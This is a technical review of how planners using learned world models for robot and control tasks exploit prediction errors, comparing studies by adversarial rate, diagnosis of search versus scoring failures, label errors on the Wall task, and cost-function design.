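*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) studied planning with a learned model. Its first case, a simulated chemical reactor, comes closest to the goal-reaching setup because the objective was the Euclidean distance to three target readings. The planner had to raise the product rate from 100 to 130 kmol per hour while bringing the pressure and a waste stream's composition to set values. The model, a recurrent network with 80 units, learned from about 500,000 steps of simulated operation under conventional controllers.

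The planner used 10,000 iterations of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, to optimize 300 settings for each of three valves. It started from the valve settings of the conventional controllers, which work but are slow. The optimized plan moved the valves abruptly. The reactor departed from the predicted course and its pressure exceeded the safety limit, even though the model had plenty of data. (The main text gives the limit as 300 kPa and the appendix gives it as 3,000 kPa. The appendix must be right, because the target pressure was 2,850 kPa.)

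A modified planner reached the target in about ten hours of simulated time, but no plan could reach it immediately. If the distance to the target is summed over every step, as in the paper's general formula, the lowest achievable total is above zero, so a plan that the model wrongly predicts will jump straight to the target scores better than any accurately predicted plan. In this respect, the reactor task resembles one with an unreachable goal. But this is a single example, and the simulation ran the plan from start to finish without replanning.

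The second case was Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged body with six joints that earns reward for running forward. After five episodes of training, Boney and colleagues optimized a plan and compared the rewards the model predicted with those the plan earned. With Adam, the plan did not earn the high rewards that the model predicted. The gap was smaller with CEM. A follow-up paper, *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019), again found that predicted and real rewards diverged under CEM. Both papers present the gap as curves for individual moments in an episode, which establish its direction but not its average size or how often it occurs.

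There was no such gap on Cartpole, where the planner swings up a pole by moving a cart. Boney and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of action dimensions, one on Cartpole and six on Half-cheetah. Their results on Reacher and Pusher don't fit this explanation well. Both tasks use a simulated arm with seven joints, but a remedy that helped on Half-cheetah brought little or no improvement.

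The reward may matter more. Reacher and Pusher base the reward on distance to a target position, so a target within reach helps keep the planner from exploiting model errors, just as a reachable goal image does. Half-cheetah rewards speed, and a model can always predict a higher speed than the body can reach. But Half-cheetah's feet also keep striking the ground, and none of these studies changed the reward while keeping the body the same, so the effect of the reward can't be separated from that of the body.

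### A penalty on unfamiliar plans

The remedy adds a penalty for plans that look unlike the recordings. It uses a denoising autoencoder, a network g that receives recorded observations and actions with random noise added and learns to restore the originals. For the best possible such network,

g(x) − x = σ² ∇ log p(x),

where σ is the scale of the noise and p(x) is the density of the noisy data around x. The right-hand side points toward more familiar data. The planner then maximizes

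imagined return − α Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²,

where the sum runs over short stretches x of the plan and α sets the weight of the penalty. If a stretch resembles the recordings, the network changes it little and the penalty is small.

Boney and colleagues tested the penalty on Half-cheetah with PETS, a method that plans with several networks. They trained three PETS models for 300 episodes each and ran five test episodes per model. CEM's average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967 with the penalty. This 18% gain was smaller than the standard deviation in either condition (2,865 and 3,216). Adam failed completely without the penalty because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. With the penalty, it reached 12,796.

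The test put Adam at a disadvantage to CEM. The PETS models had learned from episodes that CEM planned, so their training data included the real results of CEM's mistakes but not of Adam's. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) used the same planner during training and testing, and its gradient planner did not collapse. It scored 184 on a similar running task, against 165 for CEM, and 663 against 82 on a reaching task, but CEM won on Cartpole, 563 to 470. That paper used a different model, so this is only a hint that the training data contributed to Adam's failure.

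The penalty can be zero even for a plan that resembles none of the recordings. Suppose the recordings show an agent passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, but never heading for the middle. The density reaches a minimum halfway between the two groups, so its gradient is zero and so is the penalty. In their follow-up, Boney and colleagues acknowledged that the denoising error is not an accurate measure of familiarity for CEM, and trained a network to estimate the (unnormalized) log density instead. The new estimate scored 13,052 on the PETS test, about the same as the original penalty, but did better when the model had to learn Half-cheetah and Ant, a four-legged runner, from scratch.

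The penalty also discourages exploration. When Boney and colleagues trained with it from the beginning, Half-cheetah learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten, well short of what PETS eventually achieved. Adding random noise to the actions helped. Reduced exploration doesn't harm a world model trained once on fixed recordings, but the penalty still counts against any good plan that doesn't resemble those recordings.

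### A control with a perfect model

A gap between predicted and obtained reward could come from the planner as well as the model. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, tested for this by running the same planner with the simulator in place of the learned model. The five tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, walking on two legs and making a humanoid stand. The networks took physical states as input instead of images and learned from 500 recorded episodes per task. The planner was a light version of CEM that used 200 or 500 samples and ran one iteration before each replanning.

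At each step, Lutter and colleagues subtracted the reward the planner obtained from the reward it expected. The planner rarely overestimated the reward with the simulator but often did with the learned models, so the overestimates came from the models. On four tasks, the most common difference with the learned models was still zero, and the planner obtained only slightly less reward than with the simulator. On the humanoid task, it overestimated the reward at almost every step, and its plans had the humanoid floating in mid-air. The model also made wrong predictions for ordinary action sequences on that task, so a poor model explains part of the failure.

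The ball-in-cup task gives the clearest case of exploitation. The planner has to swing a ball into a cup, but it often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted the collision for ordinary action sequences and missed it only for a sequence that the search found. For tasks with sparse rewards, Lutter and colleagues substituted a smoother reward based on the Euclidean distance to a goal state. With such a reward, a shortcut through the cup earns a higher reward, just as a shortcut through the wall does on the Wall task. The goal in the ball-in-cup task was reachable.

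The finger task was also more prone to exploitation than the others, and Lutter and colleagues link this to contact between two moving bodies. Near a contact, a tiny change in the actions determines whether the ball bounces off or gets past, so a small prediction error can change the reward a lot. Two such tasks at most suggest a pattern, but it is relevant to robots that push and grasp things.

Prediction error was also a poor guide to how well the planner performed. On the ball-in-cup task, the planner did well only with a model that predicted in steps of about 1/25 of a second, although that model's error was roughly ten times that of a model with steps half as long. Training on longer predicted sequences kept reducing the error, but reward was highest with sequences of three to five steps.

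For networks that make a single prediction without estimating its uncertainty, using an ensemble doubled the reward on ball in cup and raised it by up to 20% on the other tasks that the planner could solve. Lutter and colleagues still conclude that ensembles are not sufficient to prevent exploitation. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, had concluded that an ensemble is sufficient if the predicted sequences are short. The two results are compatible because the planners of Lutter and colleagues looked 19 to 125 steps ahead, while Janner and colleagues trained a policy on short sequences that each started from a recorded state, which left errors little time to accumulate.

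The studies disagree about the effect of replanning. Boney and colleagues argue that it makes exploitation worse, because each search continues from the previous plan and so optimizes the same actions for longer. Lutter and colleagues expected infrequent replanning to be worse. When they replanned less often on the ball in cup and walking tasks, reward fell sharply for models that predict a distribution of outcomes and held steady for models that predict a single outcome.

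### What carries over to goal images

In the reactor, Half-cheetah and ball-in-cup experiments, the program calculated the reward from physical quantities such as pressure, speed and position, so the score would have been correct if the model had predicted these correctly. A latent distance, by contrast, can be misleading even when the prediction is perfect. The experiments also summed rewards over all steps, whereas planners such as DINO-WM's score only the final embedding, so a single false prediction at the end could make a plan look good.

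None of these studies set a target that no action could reach. A simple test in Reacher would be to move the target beyond the arm's length, repeat the comparison of expected and obtained reward, and record whether the gap widens and the joints move more violently. The reactor's pressure and the unstable simulator states are the only signs in these studies that exploitation can produce dangerous actions, and both come from the Adam optimizer, not the samplers that DINO-WM and LeWM use. The early studies also did not count how often continued search replaces a working plan with a failing one. Tian and colleagues have since counted this for latent world models, using goals that the agent could reach.

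## How often a longer search ends in a plan that fails

After each iteration of a search, Tian and colleagues took the plan that the planner would have returned if it had stopped there, and ran it in the simulator from the same starting state, without replanning. A search of 30 iterations therefore gives 30 results for the same problem. Their main tests used CEM, with the original DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems and with LeWM on 200 problems each from Cube and TwoRoom.

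### Success after each iteration

On Wall, the share of problems that the current plan solved rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30. A search of 60 iterations ended at 0.28. The median true cost started to rise after iteration 11, while the predicted cost kept falling.

| Task | Success at the best iteration | After 30 iterations | After 60 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
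| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks, but success declined sharply only on Wall. On Cube and TwoRoom, the drop by iteration 30 was fewer than a dozen problems out of 200. Part of that drop may be chance, because the best iteration is known only in hindsight. When Tian and colleagues used separate problems to choose the stopping point, success was 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube, but the 0.77 on TwoRoom was no better than after the full search.

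Drawing more plans per iteration did not help much either. With 900 samples instead of 300, success after 30 iterations was 0.45 on Wall, 0.59 on Cube and 0.76 on TwoRoom, and none of the gains was significant. Jia and colleagues got mixed results from a fourfold increase. On PushT with DINO-WM, the block and the pusher both reached their goals in 70 of 96 problems, up from 62. On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM. They rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, which could be chance (p = 0.21).

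A very short search is worse still. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared 5 iterations of 64 samples with the usual 30 iterations of 300, on 144 episodes per task. On Wall with DINO-WM, a single plan succeeded 16.0% of the time with the smaller budget and 64.6% with the larger one. This is consistent with the decline that Tian and colleagues found, because five iterations fall on the rising part of their curve and a comparison of two budgets can't show a peak in between. But 64.6% is far above the 39% that Tian and colleagues found after 30 iterations. Zhang and Li used different trained weights for DINO-WM, from the JEPA-WM release, planned 30 actions instead of 25, and kept 10 elites instead of 30. Any of these differences might matter, so the steep decline on Wall may be specific to the original weights and settings.

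Zhang and Li also executed every plan in the last batch that CEM sampled. After the short search, the plan with the lowest predicted cost succeeded 15 to 26 percentage points more often than a random member of the batch. After the full search, the difference was between −1.2 and 2.6 points. The difference is small partly because the last plans resemble one another. But even in episodes where some plans in the batch succeeded and others failed, the plan with the lowest predicted cost was at most 6 points ahead of a random one. By the end of the search, the predicted cost had almost stopped distinguishing plans that succeed from plans that fail. This agrees with the result on Wall, where less than half of a difference in predicted cost carried over to true cost at iteration 20.

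### The adversarial rate

Tian and colleagues compare planners by their adversarial rate. Among the problems that a planner's plan solves after at least one iteration, this is the fraction that its final plan fails. On Wall with DINO-WM, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems after at least one iteration, but its final plan failed 64 of those, a rate of 52%. The final plan solved the other 58, for a success rate of 0.39 across all 148 problems. The adversarial rate excludes the 26 problems that no iteration solved.

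Tian and colleagues ran this test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. For MPPI they executed the averaged plan.

| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Failed by the final plan, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
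| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

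Seven combinations have rates between 14% and 68%, and six have rates between 0% and 8%. The gap between the groups is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the rates on either side of it overlap. The interval is roughly 9% to 22% for JEPA-WM with CEM on Wall (15 failures in 104 problems) and roughly 5% to 13% for LeWM on PushT (15 in 178). The two rates of 0% come from only 46 and 50 problems, so the true rates could be as high as 7% or 8%. However, Tian and colleagues repeated the test on separate problems for ten of the combinations and got the same two groups.

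The rate also counts a problem as lost even if only one of the 30 plans solved it. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one iteration, but no more than about 83 in any single iteration. Some early successes may be luck, as when a half-finished plan happens to end near the goal, so even a planner whose overall success never declined would lose a few problems. On Cube with CEM, the final plan failed on 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but the number solved fell by only about nine from its peak.

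Still, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in every case where Tian and colleagues could compare it with an earlier working plan (61 problems on Wall and 21 on Cube). This is not very surprising, because the predicted cost falls during almost any search. But it does mean that in these problems the planner had found a working plan before it moved to one that failed.

Wall accounts for 189 of the 346 problems lost across the table. Outside Wall, only LeWM has rates above 8%, on Cube and on Reacher (here a simulated arm with two joints). Tian and colleagues do not identify the cause of the 47% rate on Reacher.

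The adversarial rate varies between models even on the same task. With CEM on Wall, it was 52% for DINO-WM and 14% for JEPA-WM, although both encode images with DINOv2. In the one case where Tian and colleagues reduced a model's validation loss, the rate did not fall. They re-estimated the stored averages that some layers of LeWM use to rescale their inputs, which cut the validation loss on TwoRoom from 0.066 to 0.012. CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. A rise that small could be chance, but the fivefold drop in validation loss clearly didn't solve the problem.

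### Clipping actions

Some failing plans contain actions larger than any in the training data, so the model was trained on no examples of their effects. One remedy is to clip every sampled action to the range of the data.

| Task | Success | Success with clipping | Adversarial rate | Rate with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.52 | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.61 | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.70 | 7% | 1% |

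Clipping helped on Wall, but the search still ended with a failing plan on more than a third of the problems it had solved earlier. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping. The failing plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicts incorrectly, so no limit on individual actions can exclude them.

On TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell almost to zero, but the success rate fell too. The reported figures imply that CEM with clipping solved only about 141 problems at any iteration, down from 165, and lost almost none of them as the search continued. Because the adversarial rate can improve while the planner gets worse, it should be reported with the success rate.

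### Recognizing a failing plan before executing it

Tian and colleagues also tested whether any score could reveal a failing plan in advance. They took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and examined all later plans for them, some of which still worked and some of which failed. For each score they computed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

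| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

By these figures, if an operator compared one failing and one working plan from Wall and rejected the one with the higher predicted cost, they would reject the failing plan about 51% of the time.

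Novelty scores, which measure how unlike the training data a predicted state is, do not reliably detect failing plans. The planner searches for actions that the model predicts will reach the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene, so the predicted end of a failing plan looks ordinary too. That predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image is for all but one of the failing plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube. The scores based on actions did slightly better on Wall, where failing plans often use oversized actions, but they were still unreliable.

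These tests don't show whether the same scores would work for unreachable goals. If the goal image shows an impossible scene and the model predicts a state that matches it, that state might stand out as novel. If the model correctly predicts that every plan ends far from the goal, the high predicted cost could warn the operator that the goal is out of reach. But the results on Wall and Cube suggest that neither warning would appear when the goal looks ordinary and the model wrongly predicts that a plan will reach it.

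### The position labels on Wall

The highest rates for CEM and MPPI both come from DINO-WM on Wall, where the stored positions wrongly record only half of each movement in the images. DINO-WM learns from these positions as well as the images, because Zhou and colleagues append measurements of the agent's own state, such as its position, to the image embedding when the data include them.

In *ViBR-WM*, Li and Ning (2026) found the same error while using the Wall data for a forecasting study that involved no planning. They replayed the recorded actions of 16 episodes in the original simulator, and 815 of the 816 resulting images exactly matched the stored ones. The images and actions are therefore consistent, and the stored positions are wrong. The positions are off by up to 33.6 units, while the success test in the JEPA-WM release accepts an agent within 4.5 units of the goal. Zhang and Li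 also report the factor of two.

Tian and colleagues then trained DINO-WM further on corrected positions and ran CEM again.

| Position labels | Success of the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.39 | 52% |
| Corrected with the simulator | 0.82 | 5% |
| Corrected from the images | 0.85 | 3% |

On a set of 50 problems, training with corrected labels reached a success rate of 0.84, while the same training with the original labels reached only 0.42, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement. One mistake in the data therefore caused most of the 52% rate. A check on the planned actions raised success to 0.76 without correcting the labels. The mistake may also have contributed to JEPA-WM's rates of 14% and 32% on Wall, but the test with corrected labels covers only DINO-WM.

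So the Wall result is a poor estimate of how often planners fail in this way when the data are sound. It is better evidence of how easily a fault in the data goes unnoticed, because the validation loss was normal and DINO-WM had a success rate of 0.96 on this task in its original evaluation with replanning. A robot's recordings could contain a similar mismatch, for example if a sensor is badly calibrated. No known labeling error explains the losses on Cube and Reacher.

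Jia and colleagues disagree that false predictions cause most failures on Wall. They tested DINO-WM on 64 problems and classified 19 of the 25 failures as search failures.

### With and without replanning

For all the adversarial rates above, the agent searched once and executed the whole plan. Tian and colleagues also ran CEM with each benchmark's replanning protocol.

| Task | One plan after 30 iterations | With replanning |
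|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Success on Wall rose from 39% to 88% for two reasons. The protocol limits each search to 10 iterations, which ends it just before success starts to decline. With this shorter search, the first plan alone solved 54% of the problems, and the second plan brought the total to 88%. Stopping earlier therefore accounts for about 15 of the 49 percentage points gained, and planning again accounts for the other 34. The comparison on Cube and TwoRoom may also mix the two effects, since LeWM's developers report shorter searches for those tasks too.

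Zhang and Li separated the effects by using the full 30 iterations in both conditions. The agent had 30 actions per episode and either executed one plan or searched again after every five actions.

| Task | World model | One plan | With replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 75.0% | 85.4% |
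| PushT | JEPA-WM | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 61.8% | 68.8% |

Replanning helped in every row, by 0.7 to 13.9 points, but on Wall with DINO-WM more than a quarter of the episodes still failed. These gains also include recovery from ordinary prediction errors that build up over 30 actions, so they don't measure how many adversarial plans replanning corrects.

A success rate measured with replanning also leaves out the failed attempts that came before a success. In the Wall test by Tian and colleagues, the first plan failed in 46% of the problems. In about a third of all problems, the agent succeeded only after replanning, and the benchmark counts these as full successes. A failed attempt does no harm in a simulation, but a real robot would have carried out the movements before it could plan again.

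### Unreachable goals and unsafe motion

The adversarial rate counts only problems that some plan solves, so it excludes those with unreachable goals. Adding 100 Wall problems with the door shut would leave the rate at 52%, whatever the planner did on them.

The rate also leaves out some failures on reachable goals. If false predictions misdirect the search from the first iteration, it never finds a working plan that it could later lose. Some of the 26 Wall problems that CEM never solved may have failed this way. The model with labels corrected from the images solved 85% of the Wall problems with one plan, so at least 85% of the goals could be reached within 25 actions. The rest may have been too far away for a single plan or just hard to solve.

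For unreachable goals, the test would need a measure other than success. One could record the true distance to the goal after every iteration and count how often the final plan ends clearly farther away than an earlier one did. None of these studies reports such a count, which would also miss plans that end no farther from the goal but take a rougher route.

The adversarial rate is also limited because it measures only whether the agent reached the goal, not how it moved. An agent that stops harmlessly at the wall and an arm that drops a cube far from its target each count as one failure. The closest measure of rough motion in these experiments is the size of the actions. On Wall, failing plans tended to have a larger maximum action than working ones (AUROC 0.61). On Cube, the only robot-arm task in that comparison, the maximum action did not distinguish failing plans from working ones (0.50).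 But a plan with actions of normal size can still reverse direction abruptly or press hard against an object, and Tian and colleagues report neither the smoothness of the motion nor the contact forces.

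## Telling false predictions apart from other causes of failure

A planner can miss a reachable goal even if the world model predicts every plan correctly. The search may never sample a working plan, or the latent distance may rank real outcomes in the wrong order. A success rate counts these failures together with those caused by model errors, so it doesn't show how often a planner exploited such errors.

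### Scoring a known solution

Jia and colleagues separate some of these causes by using tasks for which they already have a working plan. When CEM fails such a task, they run the known solution ā through the world model and compare its predicted cost with those of the candidates that CEM evaluated (the set C):

search failure: ĉ(ā) < min ĉ(a) over all a in C
scoring failure: ĉ(ā) ≥ min ĉ(a) over all a in C

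In a search failure, the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every candidate CEM sampled, so it would have ranked first if CEM had sampled it. In a scoring failure, at least one sampled candidate has an equal or lower predicted cost, so sampling the known solution would not have helped.

For PushT, they took 30 consecutive actions from a recorded demonstration, replayed them in the simulator and used the final image as the goal, so those actions are guaranteed to solve the task. They built tasks the same way for Metaworld and for RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The Wall environment samples its own goals, so they scripted a path through the door, which reached the goal in all 64 tasks. Every goal in the table below was reachable within one plan.

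| Task | World model | Problems | CEM's failures | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

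Jia and colleagues checked the PushT labels on 64 other tasks by executing 900 of the 9,000 candidates from each search. CEM failed 20 of these tasks with DINO-WM. In 17 of them, none of the 900 candidates worked, and the known solution had a lower predicted cost than any of them. In the other three, a working candidate existed but a failing one had a lower predicted cost. When the researchers added 100 noisy copies of the known solution to the candidates, the model ranked a working plan first on 63 of the 64 tasks.

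A case labeled a search failure may still involve model error, because false predictions early in a search can steer CEM away from plans that would work. Jia and colleagues also caution that a larger search would not necessarily succeed in such a case.

### False predictions on Metaworld

The Metaworld problems come from seven tasks, and success requires the hand and the object to end within 5 cm of their goals. A scoring failure could mean that the predictions are wrong or that the latent distance is a poor measure of success. To find out which, Jia and colleagues executed several plans per problem, encoded the final images and computed the true costs. The true cost separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.94, while the predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. So the latent distance was a good measure, and the errors came from the predictions.

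The 0.54 partly reflects how the plans were selected. The planner chose three of the four plans per problem for their low predicted cost, so even those that failed had a low predicted cost. A second test avoids most of this bias. For each of 168 new problems, the model ranked 30 action sequences from recorded demonstrations. With DINO-WM, executing the sequence with the lowest predicted cost solved 50% of the problems, compared with 45% for a random sequence. Choosing by true cost solved 80%.

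In one problem, the robot had to open a door. The model predicted a cost of 0.79 for CEM's plan, and an image reconstructed from the predicted embedding shows the door open as in the goal. In the simulator, the door opened much less, and the true cost was 1.67. The known solution had a true cost of zero, but the model predicted 1.00. The model thus underestimated the cost of the failing plan and overestimated the cost of the working one, and correcting either error would have ranked the working plan first. The medians over all problems show the same two errors, so Metaworld's scoring failures come partly from exploitation and partly from the model overestimating the cost of plans that work.

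Many of these failures were mild. In 35 of the 67 failures with DINO-WM, the object ended within 5 cm of its goal and only the hand was too far away. Most of the failures also came from four tasks: reaching, opening the door, closing the drawer and sliding the plate. They are therefore weaker evidence than 67 unrelated failures would be.

### Changing the size of the search

If false predictions cause the failures, a larger search should lower the predicted cost without improving the real outcome. Jia and colleagues enlarged the search fourfold and correlated the change in predicted cost with the change in true cost across problems.

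| Task | World model | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.67 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 0.24 | −0.04 to 0.50 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | −0.10 | −0.36 to 0.13 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.19 |

On PushT with DINO-WM, the median true cost of the lowest-cost candidate fell from 0.170 to 0.126. On Metaworld, it rose from 0.628 to 0.667, even though the predicted cost fell slightly. The difference between the two tasks is clear for DINO-WM but could be due to chance for JEPA-WM.

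A smaller search didn't help either. On 28 Metaworld problems with DINO-WM, CEM solved 13 with the usual 300 samples per iteration and 9 with 30. All 19 failures of the smaller search were scoring failures, so evaluating 450 plans was enough to find one that the model ranked above the known solution. Stopping early would probably not fix these failures, unlike those on Wall, where the planner finds a working plan but loses it late in the search.

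### Models trained on real-robot data

The two RoboCasa models learned from DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings. Jia and colleagues tested them on short segments of 14 demonstrations of picking up a bottle. CEM solved 75 of the 90 problems with DINO-WM and 80 with V-JEPA 2-AC, but a robot that stood still would have solved 69. The object had to move more than 1 cm in only nine problems, and many goals required the hand to move only 3 to 5 cm, which is within the tolerance.

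CEM with DINO-WM solved 18 of 49 further problems from the placing phase, while standing still solved 31. The planner often moved the arm away from a position that already counted as success. All 31 of CEM's failures were scoring failures. Both models also predicted too little movement, with the predicted change in the embedding relative to standing still about a third of the real change. A planner that relies on such predictions will tend to choose movements that are too large, as on Wall with the wrong position labels.

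Part of the error may arise because simulated images look unfamiliar to models trained on real ones. Consistent with this, after further training of DINO-WM's predictor on RoboCasa recordings, the model ranked the known solution above every candidate from the earlier searches in 15 of 24 problems, up from none. But when CEM searched with the retrained model, it found new false predictions. CEM solved 82 of the 90 problems, up from 75, and seven of the eight remaining failures were again scoring failures.

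### Degrading the model on purpose

The tasks differ in many ways besides the accuracy of the model's predictions. To isolate the effect of accuracy, Jia and colleagues kept PushT and the planner the same and stored the predictor at lower numerical precision. The table gives the share of CEM's failures on 32 problems that were scoring failures.

| Precision of the predictor | DINO-WM | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
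| Full | 22% | 33% |
| 6 bits | 80% | 0% |
| 5 bits | 90% | 38% |
| 4 bits | 91% | 73% |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% |

At full precision, each model had only two scoring failures, so the drop to 0% for JEPA-WM means little. But overall, making the predictor worse clearly turns search failures into scoring failures, even when the task and planner stay the same. Rounding errors may not resemble the errors of a model that lacks training data, so the precision at which the change happens doesn't apply to other models.

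### One decision replayed

In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined individual decisions made with LeWM on Cube. They restored the simulator to the start of a failed attempt and executed both CEM's original plan and an alternative that CEM had sampled in its fourth iteration. The alternative brought the cube to the goal after 22 actions, but the original never did.

| Plan | Predicted cost | True cost | Model's error |
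|---|---|---|---|
| Original (fails) | 2.87 | 227.16 | −224.29 |
| Alternative (works) | 55.00 | 81.32 | −26.32 |

Costs are squared distances to the goal in latent space. The model predicted that the original plan would end 1.7 units from the goal, but it ended 15.1 units away. The alternative's true cost was 145.84 lower than the original's. But the model underestimated the original's cost by 197.97 more than the alternative's, so the original's predicted cost was 52.13 lower. This is model exploitation, because the alternative would have ranked first if the model had predicted the original plan's outcome accurately.

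The alternative plan succeeded even though its true cost is well above zero. Success requires only that the cube reach its goal position at some point, while the cost depends on the whole scene at the end of the plan. A planner therefore cannot rely on a cost near zero to identify working plans.

In a second case, the latent distance caused the failure. The original plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while an alternative brought it within 1.49 cm. But the failing plan had the lower true cost (207.37 versus 345.24), so even a perfect predictor would have favored it. In a third case, a change in the scene's appearance made the planner fail. Restoring the original appearance for the first search only made the attempt succeed.

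Zeng and colleagues chose these cases from failed attempts, so the cases don't show how common each kind is. CEM executes the mean of its elites, so it might not have executed the alternative even if the alternative had ranked first.

A broader test executed seven fixed action sequences from each of 900 starting states. It measured whether predicted embeddings were farther apart for sequences with very different physical results than for sequences with similar results. On Cube, LeWM's predictions got this order wrong in 14.47% of the comparisons where the embeddings of the real outcomes had it right. Because the sequences were fixed rather than found by search, this rate may understate how often a planner runs into such errors.

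### When the latent distance is wrong

A poor distance measure can badly hurt a planner even when none of its predictions are false, as with LeWM on TwoRoom. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) tested a reproduction of LeWM that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. He encoded images of the agent at thousands of pairs of positions and compared the latent distance between each pair with the real distance.

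| Real distance | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The latent distance hardly changes once the actual distance to the goal exceeds about 80 units, and it falls slightly beyond 120. A planner that minimizes latent distance can therefore do better by moving farther away when it is already far from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failures on the 100-step goals, the planner ended farther from the goal than it began, typically at 1.41 times the original distance. An observer could mistake this for model exploitation.

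Singh then changed only the objective the planner minimizes. A linear readout can recover the agent's position from the embedding almost perfectly, and planning with the distance between decoded positions raised success on the 100-step goals from 26% to 88%. Using a learned estimate of the number of steps between two images instead raised it to 98%. The encoder and predictor stayed the same, so false predictions alone can't explain the original failures.

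His direct test of the predictor is less convincing than the success of the new cost functions, which comes from actual planning. After 75 steps, the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, but this test used recorded actions. A planner may choose actions on which the model does much worse.

False predictions were a problem again when Singh tried the original LeWM weights. Planning with decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but planning with the learned estimate reached only 34%, even after the estimator was also trained on predicted embeddings. Before that extra training, when it had seen only embeddings of real images, the estimator was off by 10 steps on such embeddings and by 18 on predicted ones. The extra training narrowed this gap. A better cost function can therefore introduce new errors if it has to score states that the predictor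 gets wrong. The study covers only TwoRoom, with one training run per model and 50 attempts per condition.

The mismatch that Vesessook and Yang found between the scored and executed parts of a plan can also cause failure without a false prediction. Two plans with the same predicted end state get the same cost, even if one wastes the few actions that the agent executes before replanning, and the next plan can do the same. Scoring the executed part fixed this on PushT and TwoRoom, and scoring every step helped on a wider set of tasks. Neither change was enough on a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where planning with the best latent cost reached 26.5% and planning through intermediate waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

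### Goals beyond the planning horizon

The official Metaworld protocol sets a goal 100 actions ahead, but each plan covers only 30 actions (six blocks of five), so no single plan can reach the goal. Jia and colleagues ran 56 episodes with DINO-WM and replanning, and the cross-entropy method (CEM) succeeded in 12. In the 44 failures, the expert's first 30 actions never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's candidates.

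Those results don't show that the predictions were wrong, even though they look like scoring failures. The expert's first 30 actions don't reach the goal, so their true cost isn't zero. They may even lead away from the goal at first, in which case a perfect predictor would also rank them below other plans. Jia and colleagues therefore excluded this protocol from their diagnosis and built the shorter Metaworld problems instead.

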